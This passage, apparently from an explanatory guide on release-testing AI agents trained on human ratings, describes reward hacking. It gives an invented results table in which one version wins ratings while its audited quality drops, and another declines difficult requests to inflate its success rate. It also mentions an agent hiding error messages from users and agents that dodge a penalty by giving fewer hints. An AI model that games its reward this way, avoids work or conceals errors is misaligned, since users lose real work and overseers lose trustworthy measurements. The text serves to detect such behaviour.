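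This reward is harder to earn with flattery than one based on ratings, because it counts physical events. But an agent could still pass onions across the counter when carrying them to the pot itself would be faster, and the rule against circles doesn't cover this. Once developers train on the count, they can no longer use it as an independent check, so they have to choose one use or find another check.

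### A release test for a trained partner

Before releasing an AI partner trained with an acceptability penalty, developers should measure team payoff, ratings and audited quality separately. The auditors should have enough time and knowledge to judge the work. They should know how it turned out but not see the ratings, and their judgments should never contribute to the reward. Developers should calculate all results per request received, so that the AI scores lower when it avoids tasks.

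The table shows invented results for a programming agent and three versions of it, each trained with a different reward.

| Measure | Before training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team payoff: solutions that pass automatic tests, per 100 requests | 60 | 65 | 68 | 54 |
| Requests not attempted, per 100 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| Rating right after the session (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
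| Rating a week later | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Audited quality: solutions that experts accept, per 100 requests | 55 | 60 | 44 | 50 |

Version 1 is ready for release. Experts accept fewer of Version 2's solutions than they did before training, and users change their minds within a week, even though Version 2 has the best payoff and the best immediate rating, the two quantities in its reward. A rising rating with falling audited quality is a sign of trouble, and a widening gap between the two is an earlier warning. The automatic tests are also no longer reliable for Version 2, because 24 solutions per 100 pass them and fail the audit, compared with 5 before training.

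Version 3 declines difficult requests. Its solutions pass the tests for 75% of the requests it attempts, compared with 64% for the starting agent, so it looks better if the declined requests are left out.

If audited quality stays the same while ratings rise, the agent may have become more pleasant to work with, which is what the penalty is for. But ratings alone aren't enough to judge which agent gets more work done. People rated the agent trained by Sun and colleagues almost as highly as GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved far more problems.

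Audits are expensive, and small ones can miss real drops. With 100 audited requests per version, the 95% interval for the drop from 55% to 44% runs from a loss of 25 percentage points to a gain of 3. Developers need about 320 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size, or somewhat fewer if both versions work on the same requests.

Audits should include both randomly chosen sessions and some of the highest-rated ones, because successful tricks earn high ratings. In the bug example at β = 1, the agent hides the error message in 1.5% of sessions, so a random audit of 50 sessions has only about an even chance of including one where this happens. The agent hides the message in every session with the top rating, so checking a handful of those would be enough to find the problem. Real ratings are noisier, but the highest-rated sessions are still a good place to look.

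In Hanabi, the payoff is the average score with human partners, and the rating comes from the teamwork questionnaire. Strong players could review the agent's moves after the game with all the cards visible. Developers should also count hints per game to catch agents that avoid the penalty by exchanging fewer hints. An adapted interdependence measure could count how often a hint leads the partner to play the hinted card successfully.

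An audit becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between versions. If they train twenty versions and release the one with the best audit result, its lead will be partly luck, and may also be partly because its faults are ones the auditors tend to miss. Auditing the chosen version again, with new requests and different auditors, gives a fairer estimate of its quality.
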